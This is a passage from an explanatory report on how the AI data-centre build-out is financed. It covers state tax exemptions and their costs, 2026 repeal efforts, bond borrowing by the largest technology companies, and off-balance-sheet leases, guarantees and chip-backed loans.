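These four figures add up to more than $7 billion, though they cover different years and only some include local taxes. Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025) reported that in April 2025 Good Jobs First could find only about $3.1 billion a year in losses across ten states. The true national total is higher than either sum because 14 states don't disclose their losses, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

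Few of these tax exemptions have an annual cap, so the cost rises with whatever qualifying companies buy. Ohio had put its total commitments at $2.3 billion, some of it spread over decades, while warning that the final cost could be much higher. It then lost about $2 billion in 2025 alone, including local sales tax, according to Signal Ohio (2026). The state had based its forecast on past claims, which were a poor guide once companies started buying AI chips.

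The numbers are also rough. Virginia's come from the operators, and the state did not check them. Cobler (2026), in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*, reports that Texas had audited only 20 of the 138 data centres that qualified and found six out of compliance. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push*, Georgia's auditors put the 2025 loss at $474 million, less than a fifth of the projection for 2026. The projection is higher partly because it includes $1.1 billion of local tax.

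Some tax specialists object to calling any of this a loss. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) points out that states have good reason to exempt business equipment from sales tax, as they almost always do. A tax on equipment raises the price of whatever the equipment produces, and the customer may then pay sales tax on that higher price. This is a fair point about sales tax design, but a weaker defence of exemptions that apply only above a high investment threshold, since a small firm buying two servers still pays the tax.

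### Jobs and tax revenue in return

Data centres employ few people once they open. Company representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors, compared with about 1,500 at the height of construction. In fiscal 2025, operators in Virginia's programme reported 1,610 net new jobs and $1.94 billion of tax savings, or about $1.2 million per new permanent job. This figure overstates the cost of each job because it compares one year's savings with jobs that last longer than a year. Dividing the savings by all 9,395 jobs at the sites gives about $207,000 per job per year, roughly twice what the average worker there earns.

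JLARC's own figure is far more favourable, at 84 jobs for every $1 million of exemption. It includes jobs in construction, at suppliers, and at the shops and restaurants where these workers spend their wages. JLARC credited the whole industry with 74,000 such jobs in Virginia, 80% of them from construction. The exemption cost $929 million in fiscal 2023, which works out to about 80 jobs per $1 million, so JLARC seems to have credited the exemption with nearly the entire industry. Most of those jobs also last only as long as companies keep building.

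Tax revenue is the better argument for the exemption, and most of it goes to local governments. Data centres provided 31% of local tax revenue in Loudoun County in fiscal 2023. This helped the county lower its real-estate tax rate, but would leave it exposed in a bust. Data centres also put little strain on roads and schools. JLARC found that the state got back only 48 cents of revenue for each dollar of state tax it gave up, compared with 41 cents from its average incentive.

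Counting state and local revenue together, the Virginia Department of Taxation estimates that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will bring in $5.3 billion over five years, about two-thirds of it local, against $3.2 billion of forgone sales tax. Whether this is a good deal depends on how much of the investment would have come anyway. If all of it had come without the exemption, Virginia and its localities would have collected both amounts, or $8.6 billion. If only 62% had come, they would have collected $5.3 billion, the same as with the exemption. So on the department's figures, the exemption pays for itself only if at least 38% of the investment depends on it. For the state treasury alone, which gets little of the property tax, the threshold is nearly 60%.

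### Would the data centres have come anyway?

The department assumes that 90% of the investment depended on the exemption, an estimate that JLARC made in 2019. At 90%, Virginia and its localities come out about $4.5 billion ahead over the five years. (The department reports a gain of only $1.3 billion, but it subtracts the forgone sales tax from revenue that never included it, and so counts part of the cost twice.)

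Research on other industries points to a much lower share. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them. Bartik also thought that many of the studies overestimated this share. Even at 25%, Virginia and its localities would be about $1.1 billion worse off with the exemption than without it.

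The share is probably higher for data centres than for the average firm. Equipment makes up most of their cost, so a sales-tax exemption saves them far more than it would save an office or a warehouse. A data centre that trains AI models can also be far from its customers, which gives its owner more states to choose from. JLARC notes that the only major US markets in states that charge sales tax on data-centre equipment are in California and northern New Jersey, and that both are small for their locations. But those two places also differ from Virginia in other ways, such as the price of land and power. JLARC relied partly on interviews with companies that benefit from the exemption, and it acknowledges that nobody can determine the exemption's importance precisely.

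Donaldson (2025) describes a study of Ohio's exemption that came out between the two. It estimated that repeal would reduce investment by 35% and revenue by $500 million by 2030. This was evidence for keeping the exemption, but it also implies that about two-thirds of the investment would happen without it.

The shortage of power has probably lowered the share since 2019. If chips with a five-year life stand idle for four months while they wait for electricity, the owner loses about 7% of their working time, and that loss is worth more than the sales tax. A company should therefore be willing to pay the tax to get power a few months sooner. But when sites on either side of a state border can offer power at the same time, a saving of $1.9 billion on one gigawatt could easily settle the choice. The true share for AI data centres is likely to be above Bartik's range, but 90% looks much too high.

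### What states changed in 2026

Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict these tax breaks, and bills passed in eight, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). Only Maine repealed all of them, and only for data centres that open from August 2026. Arizona paused applications for three years after its governor asked for full repeal (MultiState, 2026). Alabama tightened its time limits.

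Some governors restricted tax incentives when legislatures would not. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, vetoed a repeal in 2025 but stopped accepting new applicants once the scale of the losses became known. Ohio lawmakers held more than 18 hours of hearings, then dropped an attempt to cut the exemption. The governors of Illinois and Massachusetts also paused their programmes. Negotiations over permanent rules in Illinois broke down again in December, according to *Data center inaction* (Doughterty, 2026).

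Virginia kept the exemption but added a tax on the electricity data centres use. Its Senate had wanted to end the exemption in 2027, eight years early, and the dispute held up the state budget until June. Under the compromise, operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, which should raise $1.2 billion over two years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). That is about $600 million a year, less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. A one-gigawatt site would pay about $96 million a year, under 1% of its total costs on Foxconn's figures, so the tax is unlikely to drive many projects away. Members of the legislature's tax panel were still clashing over the issue in October, according to Kutner's *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* (2026).

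Repeal failed in Georgia, where the industry's trade association said it would have signalled that the state was closed for business. In Pennsylvania, both chambers passed repeal language in June, but no bill had reached the governor by September, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026). Texas may be the biggest test, because Governor Greg Abbott has promised to work for repeal when the legislature meets in 2027. Kentucky expanded its exemption in 2025, but it taxes the electricity that data centres use. Leddy (2026), in *Multistate Monitor*, quotes a tax lawyer who calculates that one 650-megawatt site could more than double funding per pupil in one of the state's smallest school districts.

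Most of these measures do little about the losses already under way. The pauses in Ohio and Arizona apply only to new applicants, so companies with existing agreements can keep buying chips tax-free, in some cases for decades. According to E&E News, the trade association says even these limited changes make states harder to invest in, because developers want to know the rules years ahead.

### More data centres, or the same ones elsewhere

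State exemptions mostly move projects from one state to another. A state that offers one gains an advantage of nearly 6% over a neighbour that doesn't, but the advantage disappears when the neighbour copies it. By 2024, 38 states charged no sales tax on this equipment, so most were giving up revenue just to match their competitors. A state that repeals its exemption alone risks losing projects, which helps to explain why so many repeal bills failed. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* proposes that federal policymakers disqualify data centres from state and local incentives nationwide. That would end the bidding between states, though some projects might go abroad.

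The exemptions are so common that, like the federal write-off, they also make building cheaper across most of the country. Economists often assume that companies buy 1% more equipment for each 1% fall in its cost. On that assumption, the two tax breaks together would raise demand for equipment by nearly 10%. The actual increase is probably smaller while power and chips are scarce, because suppliers then take some of the benefit by charging higher prices. Even a 10% increase would explain little of a boom in which the four largest spenders raised their capital expenditure by 84% in a year.

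The two tax breaks also do not rescue a project that fails to cover its costs before tax. With both in place, $100 of chips has to earn $28 in the first year, the same as if there were no corporate or sales tax. The exception is a project that also deducts the interest on its debt, and more projects do so as borrowing grows.

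## Borrowing by the largest technology companies

In 2024 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together sold about $20 billion of bonds. They sold $93 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to data from the fund manager Vanguard in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Most of them can carry this debt easily for now, but they will need to keep borrowing unless their income continues to grow fast and their spending levels off.

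### How spending outgrew cash flow

Amazon has the largest known shortfall. Its free cash flow was $38.2 billion in 2024 and $11.2 billion in 2025, according to Amazon (2026), and fell to negative $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. Cash from operations rose by $37.6 billion over the year, but spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, to about $211 billion. 龙 reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the company can afford its spending plan.

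Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, its second consecutive negative quarter. Capital expenditure more than doubled from a year earlier, while cash from operations fell by 13% to $42.3 billion. Part of that fall may be temporary, since Rijo traces it mainly to items such as tax payments, unpaid customer bills and growing inventory. Over the first nine months of the year, operating cash flow was still up 13%. But Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its annual plan. If its operations bring in the same cash as in the third quarter, it will be $21–31 billion short. That helps explain why it raised $41 billion from notes and new shares in a quarter when it was short by only $9 billion.

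Meta's free cash flow was close to break-even, at negative $2.1 billion for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Its costs are a bigger worry, because they rose by 68% while revenue rose by 26%, which cut operating income by 37% (Meta, 2026).

The table sets these figures beside the bonds that Brill of Invesco lists for each company in 2026.

| Company | Free cash flow | Bonds sold in 2026 |
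| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | −$42.4 billion (year to September) | $99 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion (third quarter); +$19.7 billion (year to September) | $80 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion (third quarter) | $25 billion |
| Oracle | negative | $25 billion |
| Microsoft | positive, and expected to stay so through June 2027 | none listed |

Unlike the other large technology companies, Microsoft can pay for its data centres without borrowing as long as its free cash flow stays positive.

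### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI borrowing in 2026 range from $132 billion to more than $680 billion. They are compatible because they cover different borrowers, kinds of debt and periods.

| Who counted | What the total covers | Period in 2026 | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanguard | Bonds of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | January to July | $132 billion |
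| Brill | Bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, in all currencies | to late November | $229 billion |
| Bank of England | AI-related bonds of hyperscalers | full year (forecast) | over $305 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Debt tied to advanced computing, from all kinds of borrower | to October | over $680 billion |

The Federal Reserve's total is the broadest. Lichtenberg compares it with $130 billion in all of 2023. *美联储重磅报告* (樊志菁, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same Fed report, explains that this debt is no longer just corporate bonds. It also includes private loans, structured credit (securities backed by a pool of loans or rents) and project finance (debt to be repaid from a single project's income). Technology companies with investment-grade ratings, which agencies give to borrowers they consider fairly safe, issued most of the debt.

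The Bank of England's forecast covers only the hyperscalers' AI-related bonds. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank counts bonds sold by chip makers and data-centre operators separately. With those bonds included, the industry would borrow more this year than the British government. The Bank's forecast is well above Brill's total, partly because it runs to the end of December and probably because the Bank treats more companies as hyperscalers. Vanguard's total is even lower than Brill's because it stops in July, and it may leave out most of the $71 billion that Amazon and Alphabet raised in foreign currencies.

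Estimates of technology companies' share of the bond market also vary widely. The Fed estimates that advanced computing accounts for about 31% of investment-grade bonds issued by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers at about 8% of investment-grade corporate issuance, and Vanguard puts the five companies it counts at 11% of the US supply. The Fed's share is higher because it includes more technology borrowers and compares them with a smaller market that excludes banks, the largest issuers of bonds. The Bank of England's 8% implies a total market of about $3.8 trillion, which must include banks and is probably global.

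All these figures measure new borrowing in a year. The Fed also estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing is outstanding. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects the combined debt of seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026. The $800 billion includes money the companies borrowed for other purposes, so it isn't simply part of the $1.1 trillion.

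Many of the new bonds last for 20 or 30 years, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. A company that buys chips with a 30-year bond will still be paying interest when it is using its fifth or sixth set of chips. Bondholders therefore rely on the company's general income for decades, and the chips give them little protection. But long bonds make a sudden crisis less likely, because the borrower doesn't have to find new lenders every few years.

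### How lenders show doubt

A bond's coupon is the interest it pays each year as a percentage of its face value. The company normally sets the coupon when it sells the bond, at about the rate investors demand that day. Coupons are a poor guide to the borrower's own risk because those on new bonds also rise when interest rates rise generally.

The credit spread removes most of that general effect. If a ten-year government bond yields 4.5% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5.3%, the spread is 0.8 percentage points, or 80 basis points. Lenders want the extra yield because the company might default, and because its bonds may be harder to sell quickly.

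To persuade investors to buy its new bonds instead of ones it sold earlier, a company usually offers the new bonds at a slight discount, known as a new-issue concession. If its existing bonds yield 5.3% and it has to offer 5.4% on new ones of the same length, the concession is 10 basis points, which would cost an extra $25 million a year on $25 billion of bonds. A growing concession is often the first sign that investors hold as much of one borrower's debt as they want, even if they still expect repayment.

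A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The premium gives a rough estimate of the risk:

yearly chance of default ≈ premium / share of the debt lost in a default

If the premium is 1% a year and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the implied chance of default is about 1.7% a year. The true chance is usually lower because the premium also includes a reward to the seller for taking the risk.

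Lenders can also ask for safer terms. Brill writes that bond investors increasingly want AI projects to be finished before they lend, and want faster repayment and stronger claims on the leases and collateral. A borrower that accepts such terms might pay the same spread as before, so spreads alone can understate how cautious lenders have become.

### General interest rates and company risk

Borrowing costs had risen for almost everyone by autumn 2026. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says the major central banks were raising interest rates because higher energy prices had pushed up inflation. It also says that worries about government finances had pushed up long-term yields. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says government bond yields in several rich countries were close to their highest in two decades.

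Credit spreads in the wider market barely moved. Brill puts the average investment-grade spread at just under 80 basis points, which is still low, while total yields were higher than during about 80% of the past decade. The Fed also found that US government yields rose markedly, while spreads changed little for investment-grade companies and rose slightly for riskier ones. So most of the increase in a typical company's borrowing costs came from higher interest rates generally, regardless of what investors thought of that company.

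The hyperscalers did worse than this average. John Queen, a bond manager at Capital Group, told Chief Investment Officer that some bonds rated AA or A from companies of this type were trading like bonds rated BBB, the lowest investment grade, or BB, which is below investment grade. Investors were therefore demanding yields that normally go with a much weaker borrower. The cost of default swaps on hyperscalers' debt also rose in September, while the cost of swaps on banks' debt held steady. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, concluded that investors were worried about the hyperscalers' finances.

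Another possible reason is that many funds limit how much they lend to one company, so they may demand a higher yield on its fifth large bond of the year even if they think default is no more likely than before. The rise in swap costs is better evidence of doubt because a swap isn't a new bond that somebody has to buy. But it isn't conclusive, because investors who hold a lot of one company's bonds often buy swaps to protect themselves, which also pushes up the price.

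The risk to lenders varies widely between companies. Microsoft poses the least because it has positive free cash flow and a large software business. Meta's advertising income still pays for nearly all its spending, but its profits are falling and it has no large cloud business through which to rent out computing it doesn't need. Oracle is less able to absorb a setback because it has heavy debts and a lower credit rating than its large rivals. Brill identifies it as the company whose spreads widened because investors questioned how much money it would need.

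CoreWeave is riskier than all three because it depends on renting out AI chips. Queen avoids companies with a single source of revenue, since they would suffer most if AI disappoints. CoreWeave is also hurt more when interest rates rise generally, because it has more debt for its size. Lenders could therefore charge these four companies very different rates even if they had the same view of AI demand.

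The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates (rates after inflation) worldwide by adding to the demand for capital. If so, the AI boom has caused some of the rise in general interest rates that looks unrelated to it, and other companies and governments are also paying more to borrow as a result.

Higher spreads alone are unlikely to stop the strongest companies from building. An extra half a percentage point of interest on the full $47 billion cost of Foxconn's one-gigawatt data centre would add about $235 million a year, or roughly 2% of what the site has to earn. Queen doubts that companies expecting returns of 30% or more on AI care much about paying an extra half a percentage point, or even a full one. Companies that depend on borrowing are more vulnerable, because lenders may refuse to lend to them at all.

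### Can earnings keep up with the debt?

Brill argues that the debt is less alarming than headlines about record bond sales suggest. Since the end of 2024, the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) have grown by $323 billion. The companies could repay the extra debt in a little over a year if they put all the extra earnings towards it. Brill cites projections that EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029. Invesco expects free cash flow to reach a low of about negative $200 billion in 2027 and to be positive again by 2029.

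Invesco may hold these companies' bonds and so benefit if other investors stay confident. But Brill also writes that Invesco is holding back cash because he expects the bonds to get cheaper, which could discourage other investors from buying now.

EBITDA leaves out the cost of the chips. This matters more for AI companies than for businesses whose assets last for decades, because AI chips need replacing every few years. Depreciation at the four biggest spenders is forecast to more than double within five years, so much of the growth in EBITDA will go on replacing equipment. EBITDA can also diverge widely from cash flow. In Alphabet's third quarter, operating income plus depreciation rose by about a third from a year earlier, but operating cash flow fell.

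Growth of 30% a year would more than double EBITDA in three years. Recent results give mixed support for growth that fast. Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 29% in the year to September, and the company projects that revenue at AWS, its cloud business, will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Amazon could plausibly reach 30% if that projection is right, because AWS provides 63% of its operating income. Alphabet's earnings are growing fast enough, but its cash flow isn't. Meta's operating income is shrinking, though part of its extra cost is presumably depreciation, which EBITDA excludes.

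The forecast depends just as much on capital expenditure. Analysts cited in Chief Investment Officer expect the five companies to spend $1.08 trillion in 2027, $1.19 trillion in 2028 and $1.15 trillion in 2029. If free cash flow is negative $200 billion in 2027, their operations must generate about $880 billion in cash that year. The table shows free cash flow in 2029 if that $880 billion grows at different rates, both with the spending analysts expect and with spending that keeps rising by 20% a year.

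| Yearly growth in operating cash flow after 2027 | Spending levels off at $1.15 trillion | Spending reaches $1.56 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | +$340 billion | −$70 billion |
| 20% | +$120 billion | −$290 billion |
| 10% | −$85 billion | −$490 billion |

This test is rough, because Invesco may be using a different spending forecast. It suggests that growth of about 14% a year, rather than 30%, is enough to bring free cash flow back to zero by 2029 if spending levels off, but that even 30% is too little if spending keeps rising by 20% a year.

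There is reason to doubt forecasts that spending will level off. At the end of July, the same analysts expected the five companies to spend $777 billion in 2026. The companies' own plans now total about $820 billion, although Oracle's covers a different twelve months. Flat spending also fits poorly with fast growth, because a company whose AI revenue is growing by 30% or 40% a year will usually want to build more.

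If demand is lower than expected, the companies can cut their spending, and free cash flow could then turn positive well before 2029. Positive free cash flow would therefore be good evidence that the companies can pay their debts, but not that they built the right amount. Cutting back may be slow, because seven large technology companies have more than $3 trillion of leases, purchase contracts and guarantees that do not count as debt.

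## Leases, guarantees and loans outside the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given date. Many of the promises behind the AI build-out don't appear there as debt, although companies disclose most of them in the notes to their accounts. These promises matter because other companies borrow against them. *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), by the Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh, reports that Morgan Stanley expects outside investors to supply more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers' additional computing will cost from 2025 to 2028. That includes about $800 billion from private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that such arrangements "transform rather than eliminate risk".

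### Meta's Louisiana campus

Meta is developing Hyperion, a campus of about 2 gigawatts in Louisiana, at a cost of around $30 billion. That is about $15 billion per gigawatt, close to what Foxconn's figures imply for everything except the racks, so the $30 billion probably excludes the chips. If so, the lenders are paying for buildings and power equipment, which last much longer than chips.

Meta owned the whole project until October 2025, when it sold 80% to Blue Owl, a private-credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. The joint venture, Beignet, is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. It raised $27 billion by selling bonds, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune (2025). Beignet owns another company, Laidley, which will own the finished campus, according to *Study*, by the investment blogger findvalue23.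 The separate companies keep the campus out of reach of the owners' other creditors.

Debt pays for about 90% of the campus, so if the campus lost just over 10% of its value, the owners' stake would be wiped out. By comparison, Meta's own leverage was only 25% at the end of 2025, measured on book values. Despite the campus's high debt, S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta itself, because Meta's promises back them. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that one of those promises, a residual value guarantee, set off a bidding war among lenders.

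Meta is the only tenant. Its first lease runs for four years from June 2029, and it can renew four times, up to 2049, when the bonds mature. According to findvalue23, Meta must pay the full rent even if construction is late, and gets credits back gradually. Meta also covers construction costs beyond 105% of the budget. The lenders therefore bear little of the risk that the campus opens late or goes over budget.

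At each renewal date, Meta can leave all or part of the campus. The owner then puts that part up for sale, and Meta makes up any shortfall against a minimum value in the contract:

Meta's payment = guaranteed value − sale price (or zero, if the sale price is higher)

If the guaranteed value were $24 billion and the campus sold for $15 billion, Meta would owe $9 billion. The lenders need this protection because a four-year lease repays very little of the debt. The table shows how much would be left at each date if the joint venture repaid the $27 billion in equal annual payments from 2029, at the bonds' yield of 6.58%. (The actual repayment schedule may differ.)

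| Meta can leave in | Debt still unpaid |
| --- | --- |
| 2033 | $24 billion |
| 2037 | $20 billion |
| 2041 | $15 billion |
| 2045 | $8 billion |

AI CERTs, a training company, says the guarantee lasts 16 years. If that period starts with the first lease, it covers all four dates in the table. If Meta stays in 2045, its last lease runs until the bonds mature. The lenders can therefore count on either Meta's rent or its guarantee throughout, which makes the bonds economically close to a 20-year loan to Meta.

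### Why Meta records no liability for the guarantee

Meta keeps the deal off its balance sheet partly by treating the joint venture as a separate entity. Under US accounting rules, a company must include an SPV's debts in its own accounts if it controls the decisions that matter most to the SPV's results and bears a significant share of the gains or losses. Meta's treatment is debatable because it will operate the campus and would bear much of the loss if the campus fell in value.

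A tenant records a lease when the lease begins, which for Hyperion is 2029. Even then, it counts only the rent for the years it is reasonably certain to stay, which could be four rather than 20.

The guarantee is subject to a separate test, under which Meta would record a liability only if it thought a payment was probable. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Meta's filing, in which the company says that payments "are not probable". If there were a one-in-five chance that Meta would leave in 2033 and owe $10 billion, the expected cost would be $2 billion, but Meta would record nothing because a one-in-five chance isn't probable. Hudson Labs found the same treatment outside AI at the drinks company Keurig Dr Pepper, which had sixteen leases with similar guarantees and also considered payment improbable.

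Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta is certain to owe either future rent or the guarantee, and therefore calls the result regulatory arbitrage. "Certain" is slightly too strong, because Meta would owe nothing if it left and the campus sold for more than the guaranteed value. That is unlikely, though, because Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing were weak, and other companies would then pay less for the campus.

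Keeping the debt off the balance sheet is expensive. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the bonds yield at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on ordinary bonds, which adds more than $5 billion in interest over their life. Meta pays this through higher rent. In return, it gets the option to leave and reports less debt and capital expenditure, which may help its credit rating and share price.

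Meta has since used the same structure for its campus in El Paso, Texas. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* reports that funds managed by BlackRock will own 80% and finance part of their investment with $12.5 billion of debt. Meta again has a four-year lease with four possible extensions. Its guarantee starts at about $13 billion, slightly more than the debt, and declines over time.

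### Construction loans repaid from a signed lease

Many developers don't have Meta's credit rating and own little besides a site with a power connection. They can still borrow to build if a tenant has signed a lease, because lenders treat the lease as a source of future income. This is a form of project finance.

The developer TeraWulf is building 378 megawatts of capacity at Lake Mariner, a site in New York State. Its project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The tenant is Fluidstack, a neocloud that will supply the capacity to Anthropic. It has a ten-year lease with two five-year extension options and starts paying rent as TeraWulf delivers each building.

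Fluidstack pays no rent if the site is late, so TeraWulf has promised to fund its completion. Lenders therefore rely on a small developer to cover the risk of delay, which Meta bears in Louisiana. If Fluidstack stops paying after the lease begins, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for this backing.

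To repay the $3.2 billion from ten years of rent, the project companies would need about $470 million a year after running costs. Repayment over 20 years would lower that to $320 million a year, but the lenders would then depend on Fluidstack extending its lease or TeraWulf finding a new tenant.

Lake Mariner is one of five sites that developers are building for Anthropic in this way. The developers have borrowed $15.2 billion for a total of 1.43 gigawatts, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. This is roughly three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a typical site, excluding computing hardware. Van Nieuwerburgh says debt normally pays for a similar share of buildings and power equipment, 70% to 80%.

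### Loans secured on chips and customer contracts

Neoclouds helped establish borrowing against chips. A neocloud typically sets up an SPV to own the chips and receive the payments from a customer's contract, and the SPV borrows against both. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can sell the chips or rent them to someone else. Specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against GPUs and other assets, according to an analysis from the University of Chicago Booth School of Business.

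A deal for Anthropic has the same basic structure but is far larger. An SPV called AI XPV Platform is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. It leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt doesn't greatly exceed the value of the collateral. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and must pay those lenders whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no such backing and ranks behind the rest for repayment.

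The largest supported part of the loan, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the unsupported part pays 8.5%. The difference comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because some of the difference compensates lenders of the unsupported part for being repaid last.

Epoch AI concludes from this and the five construction deals that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier computing in the near term. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. But Broadcom or Google at least partly backed all but $4.5 billion of the debt. The lending is therefore better evidence that investors will lend to AI labs with a rich company's backing than that they will lend to labs alone.

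### Securities backed by data-centre rents

Owners can borrow in another way once a building has paying tenants. An SPV buys the rental contracts, or mortgages on the buildings, and sells investors securities that it repays from the income. Securities backed by mortgages are commercial mortgage-backed securities, and those backed by leases or other contracts are usually called asset-backed securities. Investors can trade both kinds like bonds.

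One of the largest mortgage-backed deals raised $3.5 billion against data centres belonging to QTS, a developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone. Its interest rate moves with market rates. If rates rise and rents do not, a borrower without protection against rising rates has less income left after paying interest. Issuers usually sell such securities privately to large investors, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the leases.

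The market is still much smaller than the hyperscalers' own borrowing. Chicago Booth estimates AI-related infrastructure and asset-backed securities at roughly $60 billion, compared with an estimated $200 billion of private credit.

Securitisation can weaken the incentive to lend carefully. A bank that plans to sell a 20-year loan within months has less reason to check whether the tenant will stay than a bank that plans to keep it. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early research by Gete and Mercader that finds lenders are starting to issue data-centre mortgages in order to sell them. A similar practice contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis, but that does not mean data-centre tenants or buildings are as risky as the borrowers and homes were then.

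### Support from a stronger company

Several of these deals rely on a promise by a company with a better credit record than the borrower. The interest rates suggest that lenders care about that promise at least as much as about the assets. (The loans began at different times and have different lengths, so the comparison is rough.)

| Debt | Amount | Interest or yield | Who pays the rent | Who supports it |
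| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's Louisiana campus | $27 billion | 6.58% | Meta | Meta |
| Lake Mariner buildings | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | Fluidstack | Google and TeraWulf |
| Anthropic's TPUs, largest supported part | $24 billion | 5.75% | Anthropic | Broadcom |
| Anthropic's TPUs, unsupported part | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Anthropic | nobody |

Investors accepted a lower interest rate on debt for the TPUs that Broadcom supports than on debt for the buildings at Lake Mariner, even though chips are poorer long-term collateral than a building with a large power connection.

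The largest known guarantee is Nvidia's. On 17 August 2026 it agreed to guarantee tenants' leases at PORTS-Pike, an Ohio campus planned by the energy developer SB Energy, where OpenAI will rent space. Cape Fear Advisors writes that Nvidia would have to pay up to $105 billion if a tenant became insolvent or failed to make up missed payments. The guarantee declines over 20 years and takes effect only as each lease begins, so Nvidia owes nothing on buildings that never open. Some may never open, because SB Energy has no agreement with any government body on funding for the power plants.

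*The Continuity Stack* (Perera, 2026) says the support covers land, power and the building shell, and puts the initial capacity at 4.25 gigawatts. If the full $105 billion relates to that capacity, it comes to nearly $25 billion per gigawatt. Foxconn's figures imply $15 billion per gigawatt for everything except the racks, but 20 years of rent must also cover interest and the developer's profit. Nvidia has a strong reason to help, since racks for 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $138 billion at Foxconn's prices.

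If OpenAI couldn't afford its rent, demand for AI chips would probably be weak too, so Nvidia would have to pay out on its guarantee while its own profits were falling. Google could draw on its large advertising business in the same situation.

Google, which owns a stake in Anthropic, has backed Anthropic's leases at more than one site. In November it agreed to back 20-year leases on about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf site in Hawesville, Kentucky. The leases should bring in roughly $19 billion, an average of $950 million a year. That is $2.4 billion a year per gigawatt, somewhat above the $1.9 billion calculated earlier for a gigawatt's building and equipment.

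Google's support also depends on which chips Anthropic uses. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a clause that requires Google to keep supporting a lease during the first six years if its TPUs at the site have access to at least 50% of Anthropic's share of the power. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep buying or renting Google's chips even if another supplier offers better ones. The clause also suggests that Google has more freedom to withdraw after six years, so lenders may not have equally firm support for all 20 years.

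In August, Nvidia announced agreements with six financial firms on platforms to raise more than $500 billion, and said it might guarantee the resale value of equipment in some projects. The agreements remain subject to final contracts. The Federal Reserve's November report mentions such guarantees, which help AI companies borrow against GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Nvidia has also agreed to buy any data-centre capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, under a $6.3 billion deal that runs through early 2032. This protects CoreWeave's lenders if capacity goes unsold, but not if the price of used chips falls.

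### What the $3 trillion contains

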